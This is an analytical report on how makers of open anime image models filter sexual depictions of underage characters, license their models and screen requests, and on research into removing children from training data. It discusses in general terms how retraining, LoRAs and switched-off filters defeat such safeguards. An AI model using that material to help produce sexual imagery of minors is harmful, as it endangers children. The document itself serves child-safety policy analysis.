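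The company has also been relaxed about sexual content. An older version of NovelAI's *Frequently Asked Questions* told subscribers they would not lose service over "contentious NSFW material" (not safe for work). The answer made no exception for characters who look young, although a short help-page answer does not reliably show what a contract forbids.

A provider that does not keep requests can still read them. *Privacy and Security*, a guide written by NovelAI users, points out that a request must be unencrypted when it reaches the graphics processor, which cannot work on encrypted data. The provider can therefore inspect a request and refuse it without storing it. ElectronHub, which gives customers access to other companies' models, promises not to log prompts but screens them for CSAM. NovelAI's answers about image privacy do not mention screening.

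Even a provider that screens every request loses useful information if it keeps no records. Suppose a subscriber asks for a sexual picture of the railway engineer and gives her age as 34. A filter that reads only the text may let the request through, and the model may then draw her with a child's proportions. A filter that examines the picture may block it, but would probably also block many pictures of ordinary anime adults with large eyes. Without examples to review, the company cannot tell how often either mistake happens, or whether a change to the filter has helped. It also cannot tell that a subscriber has reworded a refused request twenty times unless it at least counts refusals. The count need not include any content, so keeping it would not reduce privacy much.

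Complaints are even harder to handle because the company has no earlier requests to check when someone reports a subscriber. It can close the account, which is a meaningful penalty to some extent because NovelAI allows each person only one active subscription. But it would need evidence from elsewhere, most likely the picture itself. Images that subscribers save with NovelAI's own download button contain the prompt and settings, which the company's inspection tool can read. A moderator on another site who receives such a file with that information intact may know more about how the picture was made than NovelAI does.

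American law puts little pressure on the company to keep more records. The federal reporting duty does not cover obscene drawings or require services to search for material to report, so a provider of anime images that keeps no records will rarely learn of anything it must report. Keeping no records also protects users, since records of private fantasies would be damaging if they leaked. The company has reason to worry about leaks because an intruder took its source code days after launch. But live screening that recorded only a count of refusals would preserve most of this protection, so privacy alone is not a convincing reason to check nothing.

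### Publishing the weights

In August 2024, almost two years after the leak, NovelAI published the full version of its first anime model for research and personal use. Both the Open RAIL-M licence and a Creative Commons licence apply to it. The Creative Commons licence requires credit, bars commercial use and requires anyone who shares an adapted version to use the same terms, but it has no rules about what the model may depict. NovelAI released the curated version on the same terms. It was still offering its second anime model, V2, to subscribers in 2025 and published it after that. The third and later models remain on the company's servers.

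The official release of the first model mainly changed its legal position. People who wanted it for sexual images of young characters had been able to find the leaked copy since 2022 and were unlikely to have waited for permission. Researchers and hobbyists who had avoided the leak could now use the model lawfully, subject to the ban on exploiting minors. V2 was newer than the leak, so its release gave people a model they had not had before. By then, though, free anime models built on the more capable SDXL were widely available, and V2 probably added little to what a determined user could already make.

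NovelAI has since taken both models off its service, so the only copies in use are ones it cannot supervise. While it hosted them, it could have added a filter for every subscriber within a day, closed accounts, or withdrawn the full version and left only the curated one. Someone with the published file can keep using it unchanged for as long as they have a computer that runs it. Unlike subscribers, they can also train it further on their own pictures, including ones NovelAI would have refused to use.

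The Open RAIL-M licence reserves a right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise", but NovelAI cannot remotely switch off a model running on a home computer. The licence also describes the permission it grants as perpetual and irrevocable, subject to its terms. NovelAI could take down its own copy to stop new downloads from that page, but people who already had the model and obeyed the licence could keep using and sharing it.

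### How far the leaked model's influence reached

Hobbyists commonly name the leaked model as an ancestor of the anime models that spread in late 2022 and 2023. This is plausible because it was far better at anime than plain Stable Diffusion, and anyone could blend it with other models of the same design in minutes. But the ancestry is poorly documented. Family trees such as those of Laufer and colleagues depend on what uploaders declare, and a person who started from a stolen file had a good reason to leave it out. Someone who blends two models also may not know what went into either of them. Comparing the models' parameters can reveal undeclared relationships. Hobbyists' accounts are no substitute for that comparison, and they can't support an estimate of how many models descend from the leak.

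Pony, Illustrious and NoobAI cannot have inherited the leaked model's parameters through merging. They derive from SDXL, while the leaked model derives from the first generation of Stable Diffusion, which has a different network structure, so parameters from one do not fit into the other. The later families could have learned from images the leaked model produced, if their training data included any.

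The influence of NovelAI's published methods is easier to trace. SDXL's developers also grouped training pictures by shape, and their 2023 paper cites NovelAI's blog post for the practice. SDXL then became the starting point for the main families of anime models. This influence would have reached later models even if NovelAI's model files had never been stolen or released.

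## What the makers of Pony Diffusion and its successors filtered out

Pony Diffusion, one of the families built on SDXL, began as a way to make portraits for a platform of AI characters. Its developer goes by the name AstraliteHeart and founded PurpleSmartAI, the company that now publishes the models. The sixth version, V6 XL, became so popular that by June 2024 Pony models and their descendants had overtaken the original SDXL in both downloads and on-site generations at Civitai, as AstraliteHeart noted in *Towards Pony Diffusion V7... I mean V6.9!*

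AstraliteHeart published Pony for anyone to download. The only limits PurpleSmartAI places on someone who runs it at home are what the model learned from its training pictures and the terms of its licence.

### One sentence about underage characters

For V6, AstraliteHeart started with about 10 million pictures and kept the 2.6 million that scored highest on a ranking based on the developer's own taste. According to PurpleSmartAI's *Pony Diffusion V6*, these are split roughly equally between anime, cartoons, furry art (animals with human traits) and ponies. Roughly a third are rated safe, a third questionable and a third explicit, so around 870,000 are explicit. About a tenth of the pictures on Danbooru were explicit in 2021, so V6 learned from a much more sexual mix than a model trained on an unfiltered copy of that site would.

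PurpleSmartAI wrote one sentence about minors in this training data: "Any explicit content involving underage characters has been filtered out." The company does not say how it found such pictures, how many it missed or what it means by "underage".

The missing definition of "underage" matters for characters like the 34-year-old railway engineer, whose comic sometimes draws her with a small child's proportions. Explicit pictures of her in that style could stay in the training data if "underage" refers to official age, but not if it refers to appearance. Ponies are even harder to classify because cartoon animals rarely have an age in years. "Explicit" is also ambiguous. If the filter covered only pictures rated explicit, suggestive pictures of young characters may remain in the third of the data rated questionable.

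PurpleSmartAI has explained other choices at length. To stop users copying individual artists, it removed artists' names from the training text, let artists opt out, and for V7 sorted pictures into about 1,800 groups by style, publishing an account of how the sorting worked. The company has a reason to say less about child safety, because people could use a list of excluded terms to learn what to add back. But a definition of "underage" and an estimate of the error rate would reveal very little, and without them outsiders can't judge how good the filter was.

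### Why tags make a leaky filter

The easiest way to find underage characters among 10 million pictures is to search the tags that booru users gave them. PurpleSmartAI hasn't confirmed that it did this. AstraliteHeart wrote in 2024 that the company had used human and automatic moderation on its training data from the start. A small team can't look closely at 10 million pictures, so people probably checked samples or pictures that software had already flagged, and the software would have needed some signal to flag them.

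Tags are unreliable because volunteers leave many out. In *Volunteers wanted*, a post on Hugging Face, the developer of an automatic tagger estimates that a typical Danbooru picture has about 28 tags, while a careful person would apply 50 or more. The developer had corrected about two million tags by hand and called missing tags the main problem.

If all tags were missing equally often, a filter that looked for one tag would miss at least 44% of the pictures it should catch. A filter that looked for any of three tags would miss about 9% (0.44 × 0.44 × 0.44) if volunteers forgot each tag independently. In practice, someone in a hurry leaves out many tags at once, which would raise the 9% figure. But users may apply tags about a character's age more carefully than tags about ribbons, because some people search for them and others block them. V6's real error rate could be well above or below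 these figures.

Volunteers also disagree about tags that divide a continuous scale. The tagger's developer found that users labelled hair "long" or "very long" inconsistently, even when the pictures looked alike. Apparent age is also a continuous scale, and anime characters look most alike in the years around 18. A tag filter is therefore likely to work best on characters who are obviously small children and worst on teenagers.

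Software can fill in missing tags. For V7, PurpleSmartAI used one program to infer tags and a second to write a description from them, according to *Captioning and prompting primer for V7*. But a tagger trained on volunteers' labels also learns from their omissions. Searching by character name partly avoids this problem because it works even if nobody tagged the character's age. It fails for unnamed characters, and it misclassifies pictures that show an adult character as a child.

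A developer can compensate by filtering strictly. AstraliteHeart had almost four candidates for every place in V6's training set, so throwing out every doubtful picture would have done little harm to the set. An equally strict hub moderator removes somebody's lawful work and gets a complaint. PurpleSmartAI has not disclosed how strict its filter was.

### What a perfect filter would leave

Even a filter that caught every explicit picture of an underage character would have left innocent pictures of young characters and explicit pictures of adults in V6's training data, and image models can often combine the two.

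PurpleSmartAI's experience suggests that Pony models combine features in this way. In *Long path to V7 and beyond*, the company says that well-trained models with the older type of text encoder, which V6 has, can draw a character in anime style without having seen that character in anime. V7 uses a different encoder and often fails at this. A phrase in the request can lock the picture into one style regardless of the rest of the request. PurpleSmartAI considers this a defect and is trying to fix it. This evidence is about mixing a subject with a style, and mixing an age with an activity may be easier or harder.

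PurpleSmartAI could have left out all young characters or all explicit pictures, rather than only the pictures that were both. Leaving out young characters would have cut many characters from a model that people use to draw the casts of cartoons and anime. Leaving out explicit pictures would have removed a third of the training set and probably much of the model's audience. Removing only the overlap gave up far less. It still has some value, since a model with no direct examples may draw the combination less reliably, and the company avoids training on the worst material.

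### V7: more pictures and a vaguer promise

PurpleSmartAI released V7 in 2025 and built it on AuraFlow, an open model with a different design from SDXL. PurpleSmartAI's *Pony V7* web page gives the training set size as about 8.5 million pictures. A copy of the *Pony V7* model card on Hugging Face gives it as about 10 million, selected from more than 30 million.

According to the card, "any inappropriate explicit content has been filtered out". The statement no longer mentions underage characters. PurpleSmartAI presumably still counts such pictures as inappropriate, but the new wording commits the company to less, especially as the card also describes a third of the training set as explicit. The company says it got better at detecting content it wanted to exclude, but gives no figures.

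Each V7 training picture also has a content rating, which PurpleSmartAI says supports "content filtering and generation control". Users can include a rating in a request to ask for a safe or explicit picture. This helps people avoid sexual pictures they don't want, but it doesn't stop someone who wants one. Ratings also have a weaker effect in V7 than PurpleSmartAI intended, and its captioning guide warns that the rest of the request may overpower them.

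In *Towards Pony Diffusion V7, going with the flow*, written while V7 was in preparation, AstraliteHeart describes a "safety framework" that all the training data had to meet and commits the company to releasing safety classifiers and a "character codex" after V7. A safety classifier that worked on drawings would be valuable to hubs, many of which have the same trouble judging them. The codex could be just as useful if it lists characters' ages, but the article does not explain what it would contain. When V7 came out, PurpleSmartAI released its tools for scoring beauty, sorting styles and writing captions, but neither its release article nor its captioning guide mentions the safety classifiers or the codex.

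### What stays on PurpleSmartAI's servers

PurpleSmartAI describes its approach most fully in *Ensuring AI Safety at Scale*, which it published before V7. On its own service, the company evaluates each request before running it, classifies the finished picture and adjusts its methods in response to users' reports. It also tries to sort content by maturity so that minors do not see material meant for adults. These checks go further than anything NovelAI describes for its image generator.

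A person who runs V6 or V7 at home gets the effects of the training filter and can ask for a safe rating, but the download does not include the programs that check prompts and generated images. Even if PurpleSmartAI included them, users could leave them switched off.

The company acknowledges this problem. It says people might argue that some content it neither provides nor endorses is acceptable "in certain local contexts", and promises to keep evaluating and constraining its models, especially on child safety and deepfakes. It can constrain a model that people run at home only by changing the training. In 2024, AstraliteHeart asked Stability AI, which released Stable Diffusion and SDXL, how to improve protection against CSAM in derivative models, but Stability AI did not reply. The request suggests that AstraliteHeart, the maker of one of the most popular open image models, took the problem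 seriously but was still looking for a method after publishing V6.

### Binding other companies through the licence

Besides home users and PurpleSmartAI's own service, other companies host Pony models and charge for pictures. PurpleSmartAI planned to share its safety tools with these companies and to require the same or equivalent measures in its licensing agreements. This could work well because such companies can be identified, have bank accounts and have a reason to stay on good terms with the developer.

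V6's licence allowed PurpleSmartAI to set conditions for commercial hosts. The licence is a modified version of the Fair AI Public License, which forbids using the model to exploit or harm minors. ScanCode LicenseDB reproduces that wording, which closely matches Stable Diffusion's licence. PurpleSmartAI added a ban on running V6, or any model derived from it, on a site that makes money in any way, so a commercial host needs the company's permission. The ban protects PurpleSmartAI's income and does not mention safety, but the company could use it for either purpose.

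PurpleSmartAI keeps some of this power through V7's licence. According to its web page, individuals and small businesses can use the model for free "with no restrictions on content usage". Companies that offer paid generation must ask for terms. The model card names Civitai and Hugging Face as already having permission and lists no safety conditions, although a private agreement might contain some.

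The phrase "no restrictions on content usage" appears to mean that V7 drops the ban on harming minors that came with V6. The switch from SDXL to AuraFlow as the base model made this possible, because SDXL's licence required PurpleSmartAI to pass on its list of forbidden uses, while AuraFlow's Apache 2 licence has no such list. A person who makes illegal images with V7 still breaks the law, but may not breach the licence.

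PurpleSmartAI intends V7.1 to be the last model under its own licence and plans to release the next generation under Apache 2. Anyone could then host those models for profit without asking. PurpleSmartAI could no longer make its safety tools a condition of using the model, though hosts might still adopt them voluntarily or because payment companies or regulators insisted.

The move to AuraFlow also affected hosts' own protections. Civitai reported that the protections in its generator had worked well with Pony and SDXL but were difficult to adapt to newer designs such as AuraFlow. It wanted to replace them with a system based on a language model, which would depend less on the image model's design.

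### Illustrious: controlling sexual content by label

Onoma AI, the company behind Illustrious, used Danbooru as its main source of training data. The training set had 7.5 million pictures for version 0.1 and 20 million by version 2.0, including some synthetic pictures in later versions. Park and colleagues write that they removed as few pictures as possible so that the model would learn a wide range of things. They describe removing pictures because of their size or shape, such as very small or extremely long ones. They don't mention a filter for underage characters, and their ethics section is about crediting artists.

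Park and colleagues' main safety measure relies on tags. When a training program randomly omits tags, a model may see an explicit picture with only its innocent tags and learn to draw explicit pictures in response to innocent requests. The researchers therefore always kept the tags for provocative content, so the model learned to connect that content with those tags. They found that leaving the tags out of a request, or steering the model away from them, effectively prevented provocative pictures.

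This protects people from pictures they did not ask for. For someone who does ask, the method probably makes the model follow the request more closely, because it teaches the meaning of each sexual tag more precisely. The method also depends on complete tagging, since the training program can't keep a tag that a Danbooru user never applied.

Onoma AI also published a "guided" variant of version 0.1. Its developers trained the ordinary model further to suppress provocative images, using a technique that weakens one chosen concept. Onoma AI recommends this variant for most uses. Like the curated version of NovelAI's model, it targets sexual content and not age. Park and colleagues report no figures on how often it fails, even though the title of the appendix section about it mentions red-teaming, the practice of trying to make a safety measure fail.

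A stronger guided variant would still have the same weakness, because Onoma AI also released the unguided model and presents it as the starting point for LoRAs and later models. People who build on Illustrious are therefore likely to start from the version without suppression, and the models they make will not inherit any.

Illustrious 0.1 has the same Fair AI licence as V6, without PurpleSmartAI's changes, so it also forbids exploiting or harming minors. Onoma AI does not commit to policing what people generate or which variants they make. The licence also requires anyone who builds on the model to disclose the training data and the recipe for any merge. This might help a hub more than the ban, because if people complied, a reviewer could learn what a fine-tune was for from its training pictures. But Wagner and Cetinic found that most such collections on Civitai remain undisclosed.

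### Anima: a modern model with no stated filter

Anima is a newer anime model that CircleStone Labs made with Comfy Org. ComfyUI Wiki's *Anima Receives Turbo v1.0 and Aesthetic v1.0* lists three official versions as of July 2026: a base model for training add-ons, a fast version and one with a more polished style. None is a safety variant like the guided Illustrious.

CircleStone Labs trained Anima on several million anime pictures dating up to September 2025 and about 800,000 non-anime artworks, partly from the art site DeviantArt. It filtered photographs out of the non-anime set. Its model card does not mention removing pictures of underage characters, explicit pictures, or pictures that are both. The card warns that the model may produce "undesired content", especially when a request is short, and advises users to add safety labels and more detail.

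A Hugging Face user wondered whether Anima contained some hidden protection, because Civitai's terms forbid removing any "safety mechanism, content filter, watermark" or similar feature from it. A reply in *Question about terms of service on Civitai and Anima usage* said that the clause came from the licence of the NVIDIA model Anima is built on, and that neither model has any of these features. The person replying gave no name or title, so this is not an official statement, but it is consistent with the model card, which leaves safety to the user's labels.

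Anima's licence is more specific about children than the others. CircleStone Labs forbids using the model to generate "unlawful content, including child sexual abuse material", and applies the same rule to fine-tunes and LoRAs. The licence does not define that material. Since the ban is on unlawful content, whether it covers drawings probably depends on local law, as with Stable Diffusion's licence.

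The licence ends automatically when someone breaks it, and that person must then stop using and sharing the model. To enforce this, CircleStone Labs would have to find out about the breach, which is as unlikely for a home user of Anima as for a home user of Stable Diffusion. The term is easier to enforce against commercial hosts, because they need a separate agreement and CircleStone Labs could require them to screen requests and results.

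| Model | Main training source | Stated measure for underage characters | What the licence provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pony V6 | 2.6 million anime, cartoon, furry and pony pictures | Explicit content involving them removed | No exploiting or harming minors; no hosting on sites that make money |
| Pony V7 | 8.5 to 10 million pictures, including photographs | None by name; "inappropriate explicit content" removed | "No restrictions on content usage"; paid hosting needs permission |
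| Illustrious 0.1 | 7.5 million Danbooru pictures | None | No exploiting or harming minors; derivatives must be open |
| Illustrious 0.1, guided | The same, with further training against provocative images | None | The same |
| Anima | Several million anime pictures and 800,000 other artworks | None | No unlawful content, including CSAM; non-commercial use only |

A developer may filter training data without announcing it, so the lack of a statement does not prove that no filtering happened. Still, V6's one sentence is the most specific public commitment about underage characters in training data from any of these makers, including those of later models.

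### When a stylized model becomes realistic

Some descendants of these model families are no longer anime or cartoon models, although all the families began with drawings and a hub might reasonably treat their descendants as such. In *Towards Pony Diffusion V7*, AstraliteHeart described V6 users' "derivatives focused on realism" and hoped that adding photographs of people in costume would improve the quality of these derivatives. V6 had already been trained on many 3D images with varying degrees of realism, which gave people who wanted to retrain it something to build on.

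AstraliteHeart planned to make realistic images a quarter of V7's training set, the same share as anime, and to include substantial numbers of photographs for the first time. The model card instead describes an even split between anime, cartoons, furry art and ponies, as in V6, but it also advertises "much stronger realism support". Either way, the Pony name no longer indicates whether a model makes drawings or near-photographic images.

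CircleStone Labs left photographs out of Anima's training data and intends the model to be bad at realism. This makes Anima less suitable for producing images that an American court would treat as indistinguishable from a real child. CircleStone Labs presents the exclusion as an artistic choice, but it may protect children more than some measures described as safety measures. Someone could still reverse it by training a LoRA or fine-tune on photographs.

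Retraining a model towards realism changes how it renders subjects but does not necessarily remove its ability to render them. A realistic descendant of an anime model may therefore still produce both the young characters and the explicit scenes its parent could, but in a style that is subject to harsher or additional rules under the law in England and the United States. A hub with looser rules for stylized models would have to classify each descendant by the pictures it makes, and again whenever the uploader posts a new version. It would also need to consider add-ons separately, because users can load a character LoRA made from drawings into a realistic model from the same family.

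## An experiment on removing children from training data

The filter PurpleSmartAI describes for Pony V6 targets only explicit pictures of underage characters. Child protection groups recommend a stricter rule for open models, under which a training set may contain images of children or adult sexual content, but not both. Creţu and colleagues tested that rule in a December 2025 paper accepted by the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer security conference.

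### The recommendation

The rule comes from *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), a guide by Thorn, a nonprofit that builds technology to protect children from sexual abuse, and its partner All Tech Is Human. The guide asks developers of open models to make "best efforts" to keep children out of datasets that contain adult sexual content. It rates the expected impact as "significant", the higher of its two grades, because a model trained on both may combine them. The guide claims only that separation makes misuse harder, whether or not someone retrains the model first. It also warns that cleaning a dataset too thoroughly can weaken a model's unrelated abilities.

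Ten companies, including Civitai and Stability AI, committed to the principles behind the guide in April 2024, according to Polgar (2024), in *All Tech Is Human Partners with Thorn and Leading Tech Companies*. Thorn's *Safety by Design Three Month Progress Report* notes that Civitai develops no models and so has no training data to clean. Stability AI's commitment matters more for anime models because many of them are based on its work. Its *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse* includes a promise to separate depictions of children from adult sexual content in its training data. Stability AI had already released SDXL, the model on which Pony V6 and Illustrious are built, in 2023, before it made that promise.

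A developer can follow the rule by leaving out either children or sexual content. Stability AI had already tried something like the second option with Stable Diffusion 2, which it trained without the images that software scored as most likely to be sexual. Researchers later showed that the model could still produce explicit pictures. In an earlier and more drastic experiment, Nichol and colleagues removed every image of a person from a training set and could not get the resulting model to draw people. Removing all people prevents this kind of misuse, but it also rules out most of what people want from an image model.

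Creţu and colleagues chose to remove children because "a person under 18" is narrower and less ambiguous than "sexually explicit conduct". This choice is sensible for photographs but much less clearly so for drawings, where a character's age is often unclear.

### A child wearing glasses

The researchers could not lawfully or ethically test whether their models produced CSAM, so they used a harmless stand-in, a child wearing glasses. Glasses, like nudity, change how a person looks and may affect whether a viewer recognises the person as a child. The researchers tested whether a model trained on few pictures of children could still generate a picture of a child wearing glasses.

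The researchers trained models from scratch on two collections of captioned web images, using each collection once in full and once after filtering. Conceptual Captions has about 2.3 million images of varied subjects, with carefully cleaned captions. LAION-Face has about 34 million images, each containing a human face, with much messier captions. For comparison, the first version of Illustrious was trained on 7.5 million images. The researchers trained only the denoising network and reused Stable Diffusion's text encoder and autoencoder, as developers often do to save money.

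The team recruited 1,135 adults online to judge the pictures, and at least three of them rated each one. The raters said how confident they were that the picture showed a child wearing glasses, estimated the child's age, and said whether the picture looked like a photograph or an artwork.

The researchers' main test set for measuring how well software finds children comes from *A Manually Annotated Image-Caption Dataset for Detecting Children in the Wild* (Kireev, Meier and colleagues, 2025), which many of them co-wrote. Two of them labelled 10,000 images of people from Conceptual Captions. An image counted as showing a child if at least one person in it was more likely than not under 18. Drawings, cartoons and statues counted too, as did bodies without a visible face.

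The labellers had to go by apparent age and could not look up who was in the picture. By that rule, the 34-year-old railway engineer is an adult in the main story of her comic and probably a child in the humorous strips, where the artist gives her a small child's proportions. The labellers failed to agree on only 63 of the 10,000 images, which Kireev and colleagues take as a sign that the task is well defined. The labellers would probably have disagreed more often over anime characters. Kireev and colleagues also left the 63 images out of the scoring, so the detection rates don't cover the cases that people found hardest.

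### How many children does software find?

Kireev and colleagues first combined a commercial age estimator with a language model that read the captions, and found only 75.3% of the images of children. Creţu and colleagues then compared more than 20 methods. Some estimated age from faces or bodies, some searched captions for words about children, and others used a general AI model to check whether a picture showed a child. The table gives the best result for each type of information.

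| Information used | Children found, Conceptual Captions | Other images wrongly flagged | Children found, LAION-Face | Other images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caption | 59% | 6% | 68% | 7% |
| Image | 88% | 11% | 86% | 7% |
| Both | 94% | 35% | 92% | 13% |

Many children go unmentioned in captions because the writer was describing something else. A caption about a whale on a beach may not mention the family standing next to the whale. Checking captions as well as images still helps, because each method catches some children that the other misses.

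Training sets are so large that a filter with a 94% detection rate still misses many images of children. If 5% of a billion images show children, the filter misses 3 million of those 50 million. Even a 99.9% detection rate would leave 50,000. Some of these images matter less than others, since a model probably learns little about how children look from a child in the far background. Creţu and colleagues suggest finding out which images matter and concentrating on those.

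About 7% of the images in Conceptual Captions show children, but the filter removed 27% of the collection, so roughly three in four of the images it removed showed no child. The most effective method for LAION-Face would have taken more than 30 years to check the collection one image at a time, so the team used a faster method that found 87% of the children.

Caetano and colleagues reported a much higher rate of 99% in 2025. Creţu and colleagues think this may be an overestimate, partly because the test included only children in images whose captions contained certain child-related words. The test also did not count fictional children, so its result does not cover the pictures most relevant to anime.

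### How hard should misuse be?

A filter that leaves some children in the data could still be useful if it made misuse slow enough. To measure this, Creţu and colleagues borrow the security game from cryptography. An attacker may alter the model, then requests a picture, and wins if the picture shows what they wanted. Because an attacker can always get lucky, the researchers measure how long it takes to have a 95% chance of winning at least once. This is the time needed to alter the model, plus the time per picture multiplied by the number of attempts. If one attempt in ten succeeded, for example, the attacker would need 29 attempts.

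The developer then sets a target, which could be as long as 20 years. Users of a hosted model usually can't alter it, so a defence has to make the number of attempts needed very large. For an open-weight model, adapting the published file should cost about as much as training a new model from scratch. A stronger defence would not help, since someone who can afford to train a model from scratch does not need the published one. Current models are nowhere near this standard, because hobbyists can make a LoRA in under an hour.

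Filtering made it harder to get a picture of a child wearing glasses by prompting alone, but a persistent user could still get one. Further training removed nearly all of the remaining difficulty, although the children still looked slightly older than those from an unfiltered model. Creţu and colleagues conclude that filtering gives limited protection to hosted models and none to open-weight ones. "None" is a little strong, but the slight age difference would not deter many people willing to retrain a model.

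The filter most clearly affected the apparent age of the children in generated images. Raters judged the children from unfiltered models to be seven or eight years old on average, and those from filtered models to be about 15. Detectors may miss teenagers more often than small children, which would leave teenagers as a larger share of the children in the filtered training data. Whatever the cause, the filter offers some protection against images of young children, at least until someone retrains the model.

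The researchers also asked whether a perfect filter would work better. They could not build one, so they tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 on Sprigatito, a cat-like Pokémon released too late to be in its training data. The model could not draw Sprigatito however they described it. After further training, it could draw the character and add glasses to it. Only one researcher judged these pictures, but the result is unsurprising because most LoRAs are made to teach a model new characters.

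### Thorn's response

Thorn has come closest to replying in *Position* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026), a conference paper its staff wrote with researchers at Carnegie Mellon University. They cite the experiment without disputing it, list partial data cleaning among 15 open problems, and ask whether removing even 99.9% of the harmful material would be enough. This is more cautious than the 2024 principles, which presented separation as a step developers could take immediately.

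Kale and colleagues also ran a small test in which they trained models on pictures of blonde people without glasses and of people with glasses who were not blonde. The models could then draw blonde people wearing glasses, a combination absent from their training data. This ability depended on having enough examples of each feature, so a sufficiently thorough filter might prevent it, but nobody knows how thorough the filter would have to be for a large model.

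The main weakness of both experiments is their reliance on stand-ins. Creţu and colleagues acknowledge that CSAM is more complex than a picture of a child wearing glasses, and that their test covers only pictures with faces. A model that can generate a child wearing glasses might still be unable to generate CSAM. However, commercial models are trained on far more images and are better at combining concepts from their training data. Researchers can't test this directly because doing so would be a crime in most countries.

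### What happened to playgrounds and mothers

Removing children also changed the generated pictures of things that often appear with them. The filtered LAION-Face model became worse at generating playgrounds. Every image in that collection contains a face, and the faces in playground pictures mostly belong to children, so the filter probably removed most of its playgrounds. The Conceptual Captions model did not have this problem, most likely because its training data also included many pictures of empty playgrounds.

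Filtered models drew older women than unfiltered models did when prompted for a mother. The LAION-Face model also drew women and mothers as paintings or other artwork more often. Filtering did not make mothers harder to draw, and in some cases made them easier, perhaps because the model no longer had to learn to draw a child next to them.

The researchers also tried a filter that wrongly removed fewer images. With LAION-Face, the mothers no longer looked older and the women no longer looked more like paintings. But with Conceptual Captions, the new filter made playgrounds harder to draw and mothers more stylized, neither of which had happened with the earlier filter. A larger training set would probably reduce the problem with playgrounds, since more playground images would remain after filtering. It would not necessarily correct the ages of mothers, because a filter that removes young mothers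 more often than old ones skews a collection of any size.

The developer of a general anime model could expect much larger losses than a shortage of playgrounds. So many anime stories take place in schools that removing everyone under 18 from the training data would also remove most of the classrooms and school uniforms. Families and younger siblings would become rare too.

### Does the result apply to anime models?

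Creţu and colleagues did not train on booru data, and their detection rates cover both photographs and a smaller variety of fictional images. Booru pictures differ from these images in ways that could make filtering easier or harder.

Tags should make detection easier, since they describe a picture in much more detail than most web captions do. Even with many tags missing, a detector that combined them with image analysis might well do better on boorus than detectors using captions did in the experiment.

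Image analysis, however, is likely to do worse. Kireev and colleagues cite earlier work in which age estimators trained on human faces performed poorly on children's book illustrations. The same problem may have affected the experiment. For some requests, filtered models were more likely than unfiltered ones to produce artwork instead of photographs, as would be expected if the filter had missed more drawn children than photographed ones. The researchers did not test that explanation.

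A more basic difficulty is that drawn characters have no true age to check a label against. A detector that labels a photograph of a 25-year-old woman as a child is wrong, even if the labellers made the same mistake. For the humorous strips about the railway engineer, the detection rate depends on whether the developer goes by her official age or her appearance.

The same uncertainty affects the finished model. Even if a developer removed every character who looked under 18 to a panel of raters, the model would still learn from thousands of adults drawn in a youthful style, and some of its pictures of them would look like teenagers to someone else. In the experiment, filtering shifted the apparent age of children to about 15, a change that is visible in photographs but might hardly be noticeable in anime.

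Creţu and colleagues trained their denoising network from scratch on filtered data, but Pony V6 and Illustrious started from SDXL, which had already learned to draw children from its own training data. Even a flawless filter on the booru pictures would not remove that ability, although long training on other material might weaken it. Only a developer that starts from scratch, as NovelAI has done since its fourth version, can repeat what the experiment tested. NovelAI could also benefit more from a filter than the makers of downloadable models, because subscribers can't retrain those later models.

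An anime developer might do better to remove sexual content from the training data instead of children. Booru content ratings contain errors but give the developer a clear starting point, and the school scenes would stay in the data. The main obstacle is that the model would probably lose much of its audience.

The findings on retraining probably apply most directly to anime, because they do not depend on whether a picture is drawn or photographed, and Sprigatito is a cartoon character. A filter may still be worthwhile for people who never retrain a model, because it should make the model less likely to produce a sexualized young character that nobody requested. Thorn's guide lists this benefit, but the experiment did not measure it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes a related point about open models in general, that many users lack the skill or motive to remove safeguards,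 while highly motivated users remain a concern.

### Safeguards meant to survive retraining

If filtering does not survive retraining, developers could look for a safeguard that does. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes a growing number of such methods. Their aim is close to the standard that Creţu and colleagues set, which is that undoing the safeguard should take effort comparable to full retraining.

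The most encouraging evidence comes from language models. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats from the training data of several models. The filtered models withstood attempts to teach them the missing material more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. Even without retraining, however, the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied along with a question.

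This worked better than removing children from image data, perhaps because specialist knowledge about viruses consists of many separate facts, and a model that hasn't read them can't easily work them out from everyday text. A child wearing glasses combines two familiar things. An image model needs only a rough idea of each, which a few pictures that the filter missed may supply.

Even the result for language models is now in dispute. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports that a mathematical change requiring little compute can make an unfiltered model appear as resistant to tampering as the filtered ones. This suggests that filtering may have contributed little or nothing to the resistance that O'Brien and colleagues measured. The filtered models lacked the knowledge when released, but that may not make the knowledge hard to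 restore.

Researchers often measure a safeguard by how many training steps it withstands. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that an attack of thousands of steps may still take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Training a large image model from scratch costs vastly more, so a safeguard can withstand a record number of steps and still fall far short of the standard.

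Researchers have tried "immunizing" image models, which means altering a finished model before release so that it learns a chosen target poorly if someone retrains it. *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four such methods on harmless targets such as particular painters' styles. The protection weakened substantially when the retraining differed from what the developer had anticipated, and in many cases the model learned the target almost as well as an unprotected model did.

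Immunization would be especially hard to apply to anime models. A developer would want to let hobbyists teach the model new child characters for ordinary scenes and new adult characters for explicit ones, while blocking explicit images of child characters. Kale and colleagues say that methods that could do this are largely unexplored. Many existing methods also need examples of what they are meant to block, and developers generally can't lawfully possess CSAM.

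Any safeguard that did work would apply only to models released with it, not to the copies of Pony V6 or Illustrious that people already have.

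## Civitai's rules for photorealistic and stylized minors

Civitai bans photorealistic pictures of minors even in innocent scenes, but it accepts innocent drawings of them. It bans sexual pictures of minors in either style. Its ban on sexual drawings goes well beyond US federal law, under which the legality of a drawing mostly depends on whether it is obscene. The rules are hard to apply because moderators have to judge how old a drawn character is and what a model file's creator intended it to do.

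### From a borrowed template to a content policy

Civitai opened in late 2022 with almost no moderation, according to Gorwa and Veale. Its staff said they had copied the terms of service from a standard hosting template and that none of them were lawyers. Some users wanted more rules, and one complained on a large Stable Diffusion forum that a few recent models showed girls who looked underage.

In mid-2023 Civitai published a fuller policy that banned child abuse imagery. It named a cartoon genre as an example, so the ban covered drawings. A separate rule dealt with models and images intended to depict "photorealistic minors".

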